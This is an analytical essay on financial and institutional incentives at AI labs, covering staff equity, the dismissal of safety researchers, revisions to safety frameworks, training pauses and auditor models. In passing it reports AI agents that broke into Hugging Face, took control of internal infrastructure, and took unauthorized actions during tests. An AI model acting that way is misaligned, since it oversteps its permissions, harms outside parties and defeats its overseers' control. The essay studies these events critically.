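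Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. METR read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and printed some of what agents wrote as they decided to join the attack. There is nothing comparable from the person who advised against stopping the run on June 27, or from whoever approved the restart. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt researchers gave the agents.

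METR was unusually open about its own interests. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that these considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR says the text notes every removal important to its conclusions. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a commenter blamed OpenAI for these restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, would have.

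The Challenger commission could question Mulloy and Lund about the night before the launch. For OpenAI, the equivalent evidence would include the on-call notes from June 27, the name of whoever approved the restart, any requests for a longer pause, and that month's launch schedule. Staff may hesitate to provide it because OpenAI has reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

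### Where the evidence points to self-interest

The executives' reply to the emails is the only decision that the evidence directly ties to a release deadline. It shows that the company's schedule took priority over a safety concern, and companies usually have commercial reasons for their schedules. It doesn't show that any executive was thinking of personal pay or shares, since someone who believed the world would be safer if OpenAI stayed ahead might have sent the same reply.

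The evidence of deadline pressure behind the July 7 restart is circumstantial. It consists of the two-day gap and the earlier reply, which suggests that executives would have wanted a quick restart. There is no published evidence of self-interest in the team's observation in May or the advice on June 27, and scattered information and underestimation of the models explain both fairly well. Many OpenAI staff own shares in the company, which could have influenced any of the decisions but can't easily explain why some employees raised the alarm while others carried on.

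OpenAI's security problems are also older than the current race. Five people familiar with the matter say in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) that some staff raised concerns about security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Competition may have made these problems worse, but it probably didn't create all of them.

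Similar incidents at other labs give some support to the idea that staff underestimated the models. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies during tests, after a contractor mistakenly gave the models internet access. According to the Inquirer, Anthropic's staff didn't notice at first either. These incidents suggest that the whole field was slow to realize what its models could do. But the labs also compete with one another, so haste could also explain the mistakes.

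The episode that comes closest to showing a personal motive involved an unrelated security flaw. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. 凤凰网 reports that Stuckey, the security chief, responded in a shared chat channel with a scornful remark about the lengths they had gone to. Wounded pride is one plausible reason, since such a warning can embarrass a security chief, though he may also have objected to their methods. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

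## Pay, jobs and the cost of speaking up at AI labs

Frontier labs pay their staff largely in shares, so an employee who loses her job in a dispute over a launch can lose far more than her salary. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, 1.127 billion of them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, estimates that the holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees were worth $232 billion at that price, an average of about $44 million each.

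A typical employee has much less than that average. Each of the seven cofounders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the sale price, each founder's shares were worth about $19.9 billion. If the $232 billion includes the founders, everyone else averages about $17.5 million, and early hires hold much of the rest. Fore cites a count of at least 400 people with $100 million or more, while Firoz (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, gives 600. Still, if Firoz is right that about 5,100 employees are millionaires on paper, nearly everyone who works on a release decision at Anthropic has a large stake in the company.

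### How staff get their shares and sell them

Technology companies usually spread vesting over about four years, with a waiting period before the first shares vest. At Anthropic the wait is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left before it ended. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI, which had already cut its wait from a year to six months, was abolishing it. OpenAI wanted new hires to take risks without fearing that they would lose their job before they owned any shares. The change also means that a new hire stands to lose less money by objecting to a launch or quitting over one.

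The Journal also put OpenAI's average share-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost the company over $100,000 per person per month.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so both labs have arranged for outside investors to buy them from staff. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at the two labs had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Fortune (2025) describes such sales as a way to keep employees, at a time when Meta was offering some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In October 2025, OpenAI staff sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. They sold less than the company's limit, which was $10 billion or more. Many of them probably expected the price to rise.

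OpenAI's staff may soon be able to sell their shares on the stock market. On June 8, the company filed confidentially for a public offering (The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

Employees remain exposed to the share price for some time after their company lists. Fore reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. An employee who plans to buy a house with money from the second sale has a reason to care about the share price in the month of that sale, and therefore about whether a launch goes ahead before then.

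### What a delay or a resignation costs

Suppose an Anthropic employee owns 120,000 vested shares and has 48,000 more that vest at 1,000 a month. These numbers are invented, but at $83 a share, all 168,000 shares would be worth $13.9 million, which is below the average employee's holding, excluding founders. A new colleague has just received 48,000 shares on the same schedule, except that nothing vests for the first six months.

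| Event | Assumption | Cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week delay, lost sales only | The new model would have raised revenue by 5% | $1,800 |
| Three-week delay that worries investors | The share price falls by 1% | $139,000 |
| She resigns today | She forfeits all her unvested shares | $4.0 million |
| Her new colleague resigns after four months | He forfeits the shares he would own two months later | $498,000 |

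The first row uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). An extra 5% of that revenue for three weeks would be about $194 million, which is almost nothing for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A delay therefore costs her serious money only if investors take it as a sign that the lab is falling behind. The 1% in the second row is small compared with ordinary movements in the share price. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), a rise that would have made this employee about $2.4 million richer on paper.

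Resigning or being dismissed costs far more than a delay. But $4.0 million overstates the loss for someone whom a rival wants to hire, because the rival may replace the shares she gives up, which a charity, university or government agency can't do. Equity therefore makes leaving the industry much more expensive than moving to another lab, and a critic who wants to speak freely usually has to leave the industry.

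### The share sale that was pending in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, about three times its value early that year. Altman returned within five days, and the sale later went ahead.

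The pending sale can't explain all the signatures, although the timing makes money an obvious explanation. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size that year, so about 385 of its staff had worked there for less than a year and had little or nothing to sell. Even if everyone who didn't sign was a recent hire, about 315 recent hires signed. Their unvested equity still depended on OpenAI's survival, so they too had a financial reason to want the company to stay intact.

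Staff also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to money. The board had given them almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, and many of them liked him or wanted to keep working with their colleagues. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in 2024 that employees had come to believe the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had said it would match their pay.

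Although the revolt is weak evidence about employees' motives, it is good evidence of their power. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman were outsiders with no equity in OpenAI. Employees could still reverse the decision by threatening to leave together.

Anthropic's structure gives its employees a formal role in a similar contest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" that generally elects a majority of the board. The filing also describes a special class of employee shares, which give their holders no money but let them vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees could use those votes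 to defend safety against a weak trust, but unlike the trustees, most of them would also gain from a high share price.

### A price on criticism

Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave a company. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement that indefinitely barred them from criticizing the company. It also barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity or be shut out of the sales in which they could turn it into cash.

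Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He thought he was giving up about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but people at OpenAI had drafted the terms and had been using them. The company dropped the terms, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

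The threat could deter former employees from speaking even if, as OpenAI says, it never carried it out. A former employee with $1.7 million at stake who saw a 10% chance of losing it would have faced an expected loss of $170,000 by speaking. The agreements also make testimony from before May 2024 harder to interpret. If few former employees criticized OpenAI in public, they may have had few complaints, or they may have signed the agreements.

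### Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", in answer to people who suspect that warnings about dangerous AI are advertising for the companies that make it. Mills notes that most others who resigned over safety had stayed for years and presumably kept their vested stock.

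Giving up the shares makes Coxon's sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't make his judgment of the risk more accurate. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but this makes a financial motive for his statement less likely, because he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that in the future, a lab under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that the fear of OpenAI and China sometimes felt to him like excessive paranoia, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Employees can sincerely hold that fear without thinking about their shares.

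Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, did not have to resign to speak. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A senior researcher whom the company badly needs can probably say this more safely than a new hire, but his reply is still direct evidence against the idea that a lab punishes all criticism.

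### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the incident. OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

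On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied telling the news site The Information about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any improper dealings with METR. They urged the company to keep its models open to close monitoring, go through with its plan to bring in outside assessors, and protect open discussion. They also warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, and said the dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

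Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) report what each of them wrote about the reasons they were given:

| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
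| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked |

OpenAI denies punishing the three employees for their views. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", Bot Mutiny reports. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations.

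Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that at least part of the dispute is about information. They disagree about whether any of the three broke a rule, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check. Privacy and security are legitimate reasons to withhold some details, but they don't explain why Korbak, by his account, got nothing in writing. METR, which could describe how he communicated with it, declined to comment.

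An employer can also use a genuine rule as a pretext for dismissing someone. Staff who work with outside investigators constantly handle sensitive information, so an employer that looks hard enough will probably find a breach. OpenAI could address this suspicion by showing an independent reviewer how it treated similar breaches by people who build products. If it dismissed them too, the charge of retaliation would look much weaker.

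In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments that partly met the letter's request about outside assessors. This is evidence against the fear that the dismissals would end outside scrutiny, though it doesn't show why the dismissals happened.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was fully justified, because colleagues have to guess what is allowed. If an employee has $4 million in unvested shares and thinks that frank conversations with an outside assessor add 2 percentage points to her chance of losing her job, those conversations cost her $80,000 in expectation, and she gains nothing personally from them. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but an employee can't easily tell in advance whether they cover hers.

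### A founder's notes about money

Employees rarely put their financial motives in writing, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed an exception. In 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk about whether to turn the nonprofit into a company and who would control it, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The court made the note public in January 2026.

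Musk's side treated the notes as proof that the founders abandoned a charitable mission to get rich. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had picked lines out of a longer private reflection. It said Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in which he held majority ownership and control, and Brockman was deciding whether to accept those terms or go on without him. On this reading, money was one consideration among several in a choice the founders had to make anyway. The jury did not settle the question because it found that Musk had sued too late.

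The rest of the notes suggest that Brockman felt conflicted. He wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk, and worried that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the nonprofit and then convert it three months later. The notes are good evidence that personal wealth was on his mind in 2017, but they contain nothing about safety testing, and OpenAI had no commercial product then. They matter here mainly because, according to employees, Brockman now makes many of the company's day-to-day security decisions, and has done so while its value rose by hundreds of billions of dollars.

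### Does equity also encourage caution?

Owning shares can make an employee more careful, because a disaster would lower the share price. Suppose a delay would lower the price by 1% and a safety scandal would lower it by 20%. She does better by waiting if hurrying would raise the chance of a scandal by more than 5 percentage points. That threshold is the same however many shares she owns, because both losses grow in proportion to her holdings. Very large shareholdings therefore don't necessarily make people more reckless about risks to the company.

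This protection covers only harm that reaches the share price while she owns the shares. It gives her no reason to avoid a 1% chance of a scandal, even if most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. If she can sell 45% of her stock by early next year and the harm takes two years to appear, the investors who bought it will bear much of the loss. Longer holding periods would address the delay but not the harm to outsiders.

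Anthropic's cofounders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Fore estimates could total more than $100 billion. The pledge weakens the simplest accusation of greed, but each founder would still keep about $4 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would also reduce each founder's planned donations by about $160 million. A founder who expects those donations to save lives has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and might act on that reason more readily than on a selfish one.

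Money can't explain everyone's conduct. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet he was at least as eager to move fast as colleagues who held shares. Loyalty, ambition and the belief that a particular lab should lead can all lead people to the same decisions as a large shareholding would.

Vesting and sale dates can help tell some of these motives apart, because companies set them in advance for reasons unrelated to any AI model. An employee's loyalty and her beliefs about AI shouldn't change much on the day she becomes free to sell. If a lab's staff report noticeably more safety concerns in the month after such a date than in the month before, some of them had probably been keeping quiet for financial reasons.

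## What labs did when safety commitments became costly

When a lab publishes a safety framework, it makes promises before it knows what it will have to give up to keep them. Nobody can observe what the team lead with the Thursday launch would have decided with no launch date, but a framework written years before a launch is fairly close to a decision made without that pressure. If a lab weakens a promise just as keeping it would require a sacrifice, self-interest is one possible reason, and another is that the lab learned the promise was badly designed. The original promise can also be a poor guide to the lab's judgment, because a lab gives up almost nothing by promising to stop at a level of danger that is still distant.

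### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In the new version, OpenAI wrote that if it could confirm that a competitor had developed or released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause within a day.

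OpenAI reasoned that a careless competitor would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This is a fair point, since refusing to help a criminal protects fewer people if he can get the same help elsewhere. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as competitors become more careless, because OpenAI's model then adds less to the existing danger. Several labs could reason this way and lower their safeguards in turn. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the competitor would also allow a large drop. If the competitor's safeguards stopped 60% of attempted attacks and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could go down to 61% and still meet it.

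OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it didn't fit the framework's criteria, and shifted priority from safety drills to continuous adversarial testing. It attributed the revision partly to what it had learned about sorting and measuring risks, and partly to its faster releases, which required quicker tests. Under the new framework, if a model reached the "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI would still "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards.

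### How much does the framework require?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand action from OpenAI. They found that the provisions request evaluations for only three of 24 categories of AI risk and demand them for none. In their reading, the clause about competitors gives the chief executive more freedom to deploy dangerous models.

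The finding that OpenAI demands nothing is partly a result of the method. Coggins and colleagues reserve "demand" for something nobody can work around, and point out that the framework is just a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything. OpenAI often uses mandatory wording, for example when the framework requires safeguards before a model with "High" capability is deployed. The 24 categories also include discrimination and environmental harm, which the framework was never meant to cover, and OpenAI tests for some of the other categories separately.

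They also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, because it deleted that level from the framework. But OpenAI had already released o1 with a Medium rating, so the deletion mostly matched what the company was already doing. They also count the chief executive as a leader of the board's Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman was one when OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, but he left it that September.

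The most useful finding is that the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers and also decides what resources go into carrying out the framework. A strict threshold gives little protection against motivated reasoning if the people who gain from a release can decide that an exception is justified.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, Anthropic had promised since the first version in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs didn't. It replaced that promise with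 recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it.

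An impartial developer could accept this argument. In Gan's model of the race, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, and Anthropic's call for a global pause in June 2026 fits its stated view. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a credible commitment by one firm can lead its rivals to slow down, and Anthropic gave up that possible benefit. Anthropic also already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made the same argument against pausing alone then. By 2026 it had far more to lose from a pause, and it may also have stopped expecting other labs to make the same promise.

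### Counting what changed

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven AI developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time. Of the 41 commitments in the Beta version of OpenAI's framework, 30 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document in 2025, and two became stronger. OpenAI also added ten. Of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved, and four became stronger. Anthropic also added 26. Across all seven developers, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them.

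The companies' own explanations often left these changes out. OpenAI's changelog didn't mention ten of its 42 material changes even in general terms, and Anthropic's account left out 27 of 86. For example, OpenAI had promised in the Beta to "continue to enable external research and government access". In 2025 it kept only the option of using outside evaluators when it saw fit, and its changelog didn't mention this. Among developers that published an explanation, 70% of weaker commitments could not be fully identified from it, compared with 52% of stronger ones.

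These counts give every commitment the same weight, so the loss of a minor reporting duty counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause. Zhu also counted a change as weaker if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. AI models did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked the results. The overall shift toward weaker commitments is probably right, because leaving out the mixed changes lowers the weaker share only from 75% to 70%.

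A company that weakens its published safety framework hasn't necessarily weakened its safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the opposite.

### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues suggest a "partial discriminator" between honest learning and normalization of deviance. If a lab is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds should become stronger or more precise. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, its procedures should become more permissive, and its provisions for matching competitors should become more firmly established.

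| Revision | Safety information beforehand | Competitors' moves beforehand | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Models getting close to dangerous capabilities, and a year of experience with safety frameworks | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led a popular ranking, and Meta had just released Llama 4 | Mostly weaker, with a new clause about competitors |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | More than two years of experience with the policy | OpenAI deployed its first model with "High" hacking capability that month | Mostly weaker, without the promise to pause |
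| OpenAI, August 2026 (announced only) | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Anthropic had released a version of its Mythos model in June | Stricter practice, with a new text to come |

OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows signs of both drift and learning. The clause about competitors and the looser procedures fit drift, but OpenAI also defined its thresholds more precisely and introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, which is what Barkett and colleagues would expect from learning. Anthropic's revision fits drift better. Kaplan's explanation is the best evidence for this, and the timing adds little to it. Anthropic also added external review and Risk Reports, so its revision was not simply a retreat. The plans OpenAI announced in August 2026 look like learning, since they followed a serious failure and made its practice stricter.

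Three cases can prove very little, especially because competitors are always active. Suppose rivals release two important models a month at random times. Even if competition has no influence on the revisions, there is an 86% chance that at least one model comes out in the month before any given revision, and a 65% chance that this happens for all three. A rival's new model can also be safety information, because it shows what AI can now do. OpenAI's February model therefore counts as both competitive pressure and safety information.

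The test also can't distinguish self-interest from a sincere belief that a careful lab should stay near the front. Someone could have voted for Anthropic's revision either to protect her shares or because she feared a reckless rival. Applying the test to all twelve revisions that Zhu traced would enlarge the small sample but wouldn't solve this problem.

### OpenAI's pause and the delay of Astra

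After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters on any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

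OpenAI didn't put a price on the two weeks, which are only 4% of a year but could matter a lot if a competitor was two weeks behind. It did estimate the continuing expense of its expanded monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That would be about $20 million for every $100 million spent on computing for those models.

OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so the exact length of the delay is unknown. On September 1, OpenAI said that the safeguards were now sufficient and that Astra would be available soon. This was 25 days after its first warning about the model's hacking ability, close to the three weeks that the hypothetical team lead decided not to spend on a cleaner test.

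OpenAI followed its framework only loosely during those weeks. It had written that it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, but in August it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. The halt rule arguably didn't apply yet, because OpenAI hadn't confirmed that Astra was Critical. By the time it did, it considered the safeguards good enough, so by its own account the rule never required a full halt. This may have been a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, but it shows that whether a halt rule takes effect can depend heavily on when the company makes its formal finding.

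OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August it announced it would revise the framework, but Zhu found no public version later than April 2025. So in this case OpenAI's practice became stricter while its written commitments stayed the same. It also didn't use the clause about competitors to justify releasing Astra with weaker safeguards, which counts against the suspicion that it wrote the clause as an excuse.

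### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic also paused some work, but disclosed it later. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company announced around September 1 that it had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after three incidents it had made public in July, and that it had briefly stopped its own tests of such models. AInauten's summary of the Axios story, which has the same title, adds that Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

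| What the company paused | How long | Position around September 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | At least 10 days, and perhaps 39 | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI: smaller experimental runs | Not published | Some still on hold |
| Anthropic: its own tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" | Resumed |
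| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most resumed, some awaiting manual review |

The 39-day figure is based on the assumption that OpenAI stopped its largest run on July 20, when it found that its agents were the intruders. I have found no estimate of how much money or time Anthropic lost by pausing.

Anthropic's announcement fits a little awkwardly with what it had said two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one. If Anthropic's higher-risk training stopped for several weeks, its pause had probably begun by then. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's, or its spokesperson may not have known about Anthropic's pause.

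The pause also complicates Anthropic's case for dropping its old promise. In February it had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, yet that summer it paused some of its training without any agreement that other labs would do the same. The two positions are compatible because a short pause to fix a known weakness sets a lab back much less than an indefinite one. But the pause shows that a lab can still stop for a few weeks despite competition.

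### Did outside pressure cause the pauses?

No published evidence shows that a government ordered either pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily" of its plan to delay Astra. In an earlier interruption in June, by contrast, Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users after a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

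Both companies learned from that directive how suddenly the government could cut off a product. In the week of OpenAI's August 7 announcement, officials were briefing the industry on a plan for evaluating models before release. Gizmodo reports that the Hugging Face break-in had also led to calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch". OpenAI had filed for a share sale in June, so it had a further reason to avoid another scandal. A company could have decided to pause under these conditions out of self-interest alone.

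Outside pressure explains the publicity better than it explains the first restrictions. OpenAI says it stopped the riskiest work immediately after the incident, but it urgently needed to secure its own systems because the agents had taken control of part of its internal infrastructure. A company could pause for that reason with little concern for people outside it. OpenAI also held back its largest training run until late August, which is somewhat better evidence that safety outweighed speed, since it could have restarted the run when the two-week pause ended.

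Both companies kept developing advanced models throughout, and both resumed most of the paused work within weeks. Anthropic's original promise had no time limit, so keeping it could have meant pausing training for months while competitors continued. Neither company has publicly accepted a setback that large.

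## Outside checks: auditors, regulators and liability

The safety frameworks that labs write for themselves leave the final decision with people who gain from a release. One way to judge how much a safeguard changes this is to ask whether it reduces what the decision-maker gains from being lax, leaves less room for a self-serving reading of the evidence, or moves the decision to someone without a stake in the release.

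A fine for unsafe releases would discourage leniency, but the team lead with the Thursday launch would still interpret the two test scores herself. A rule that any single score above 50% crosses the threshold would leave her less to interpret, though she could still choose how hard to test. An evaluator with no shares in the lab could make the decision instead, but would also have a reason to be lenient if it needed the lab's goodwill to stay in business.

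### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of such changes comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its dirtier factories to submit yearly pollution audits since 1996. Each factory hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably made up readings. The state regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, but it trusted the audits so little that it barely used them.

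For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

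In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut the share of these false readings by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors under the old system also understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system removed 50% to 70% of that gap.

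Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants where the fund paid them, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions directly and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The honest audits helped because the regulator had the power to act on them.

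The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked her readings, and checks alone would be weak if she could still win clients with a reputation for leniency. The researchers found some evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, but it came from comparisons over time, not random assignment.

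### Which parts would work for AI?

Many of the Gujarat auditors were probably lying, whereas the team lead believes her memo. Random assignment and outside pay could help in both cases, because they remove both a reason to lie and the loyalty to a client that biases honest people. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, a flat fee didn't make agents impartial. But those agents still had a client to advise, while the Gujarat auditors no longer depended on the plant for work under random assignment and outside pay.

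| Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An agency assigns evaluators to labs | Few organizations have the skills |
| Flat pay from a central fund | Every lab pays into a common fund | Labs could still reward evaluators with access or jobs |
| Repeat measurements | A second team reruns a random fifth of the safety tests | It needs the same model, tools and computing power |
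| Bonus for accuracy | Higher pay when reruns confirm the results | Nobody can rerun a judgment that the overall risk is low |

Repeat tests look like the easiest part to copy. If an auditor falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, and each reading had a one-in-five chance of being checked, there would be a 96% chance that at least one false reading was checked. For a lab that skewed one result in each of five releases, the chance would be 67% at the same rate of checking. Repeat tests work well for measuring the share of hacking tasks that a model solves, because a second team can repeat the count.

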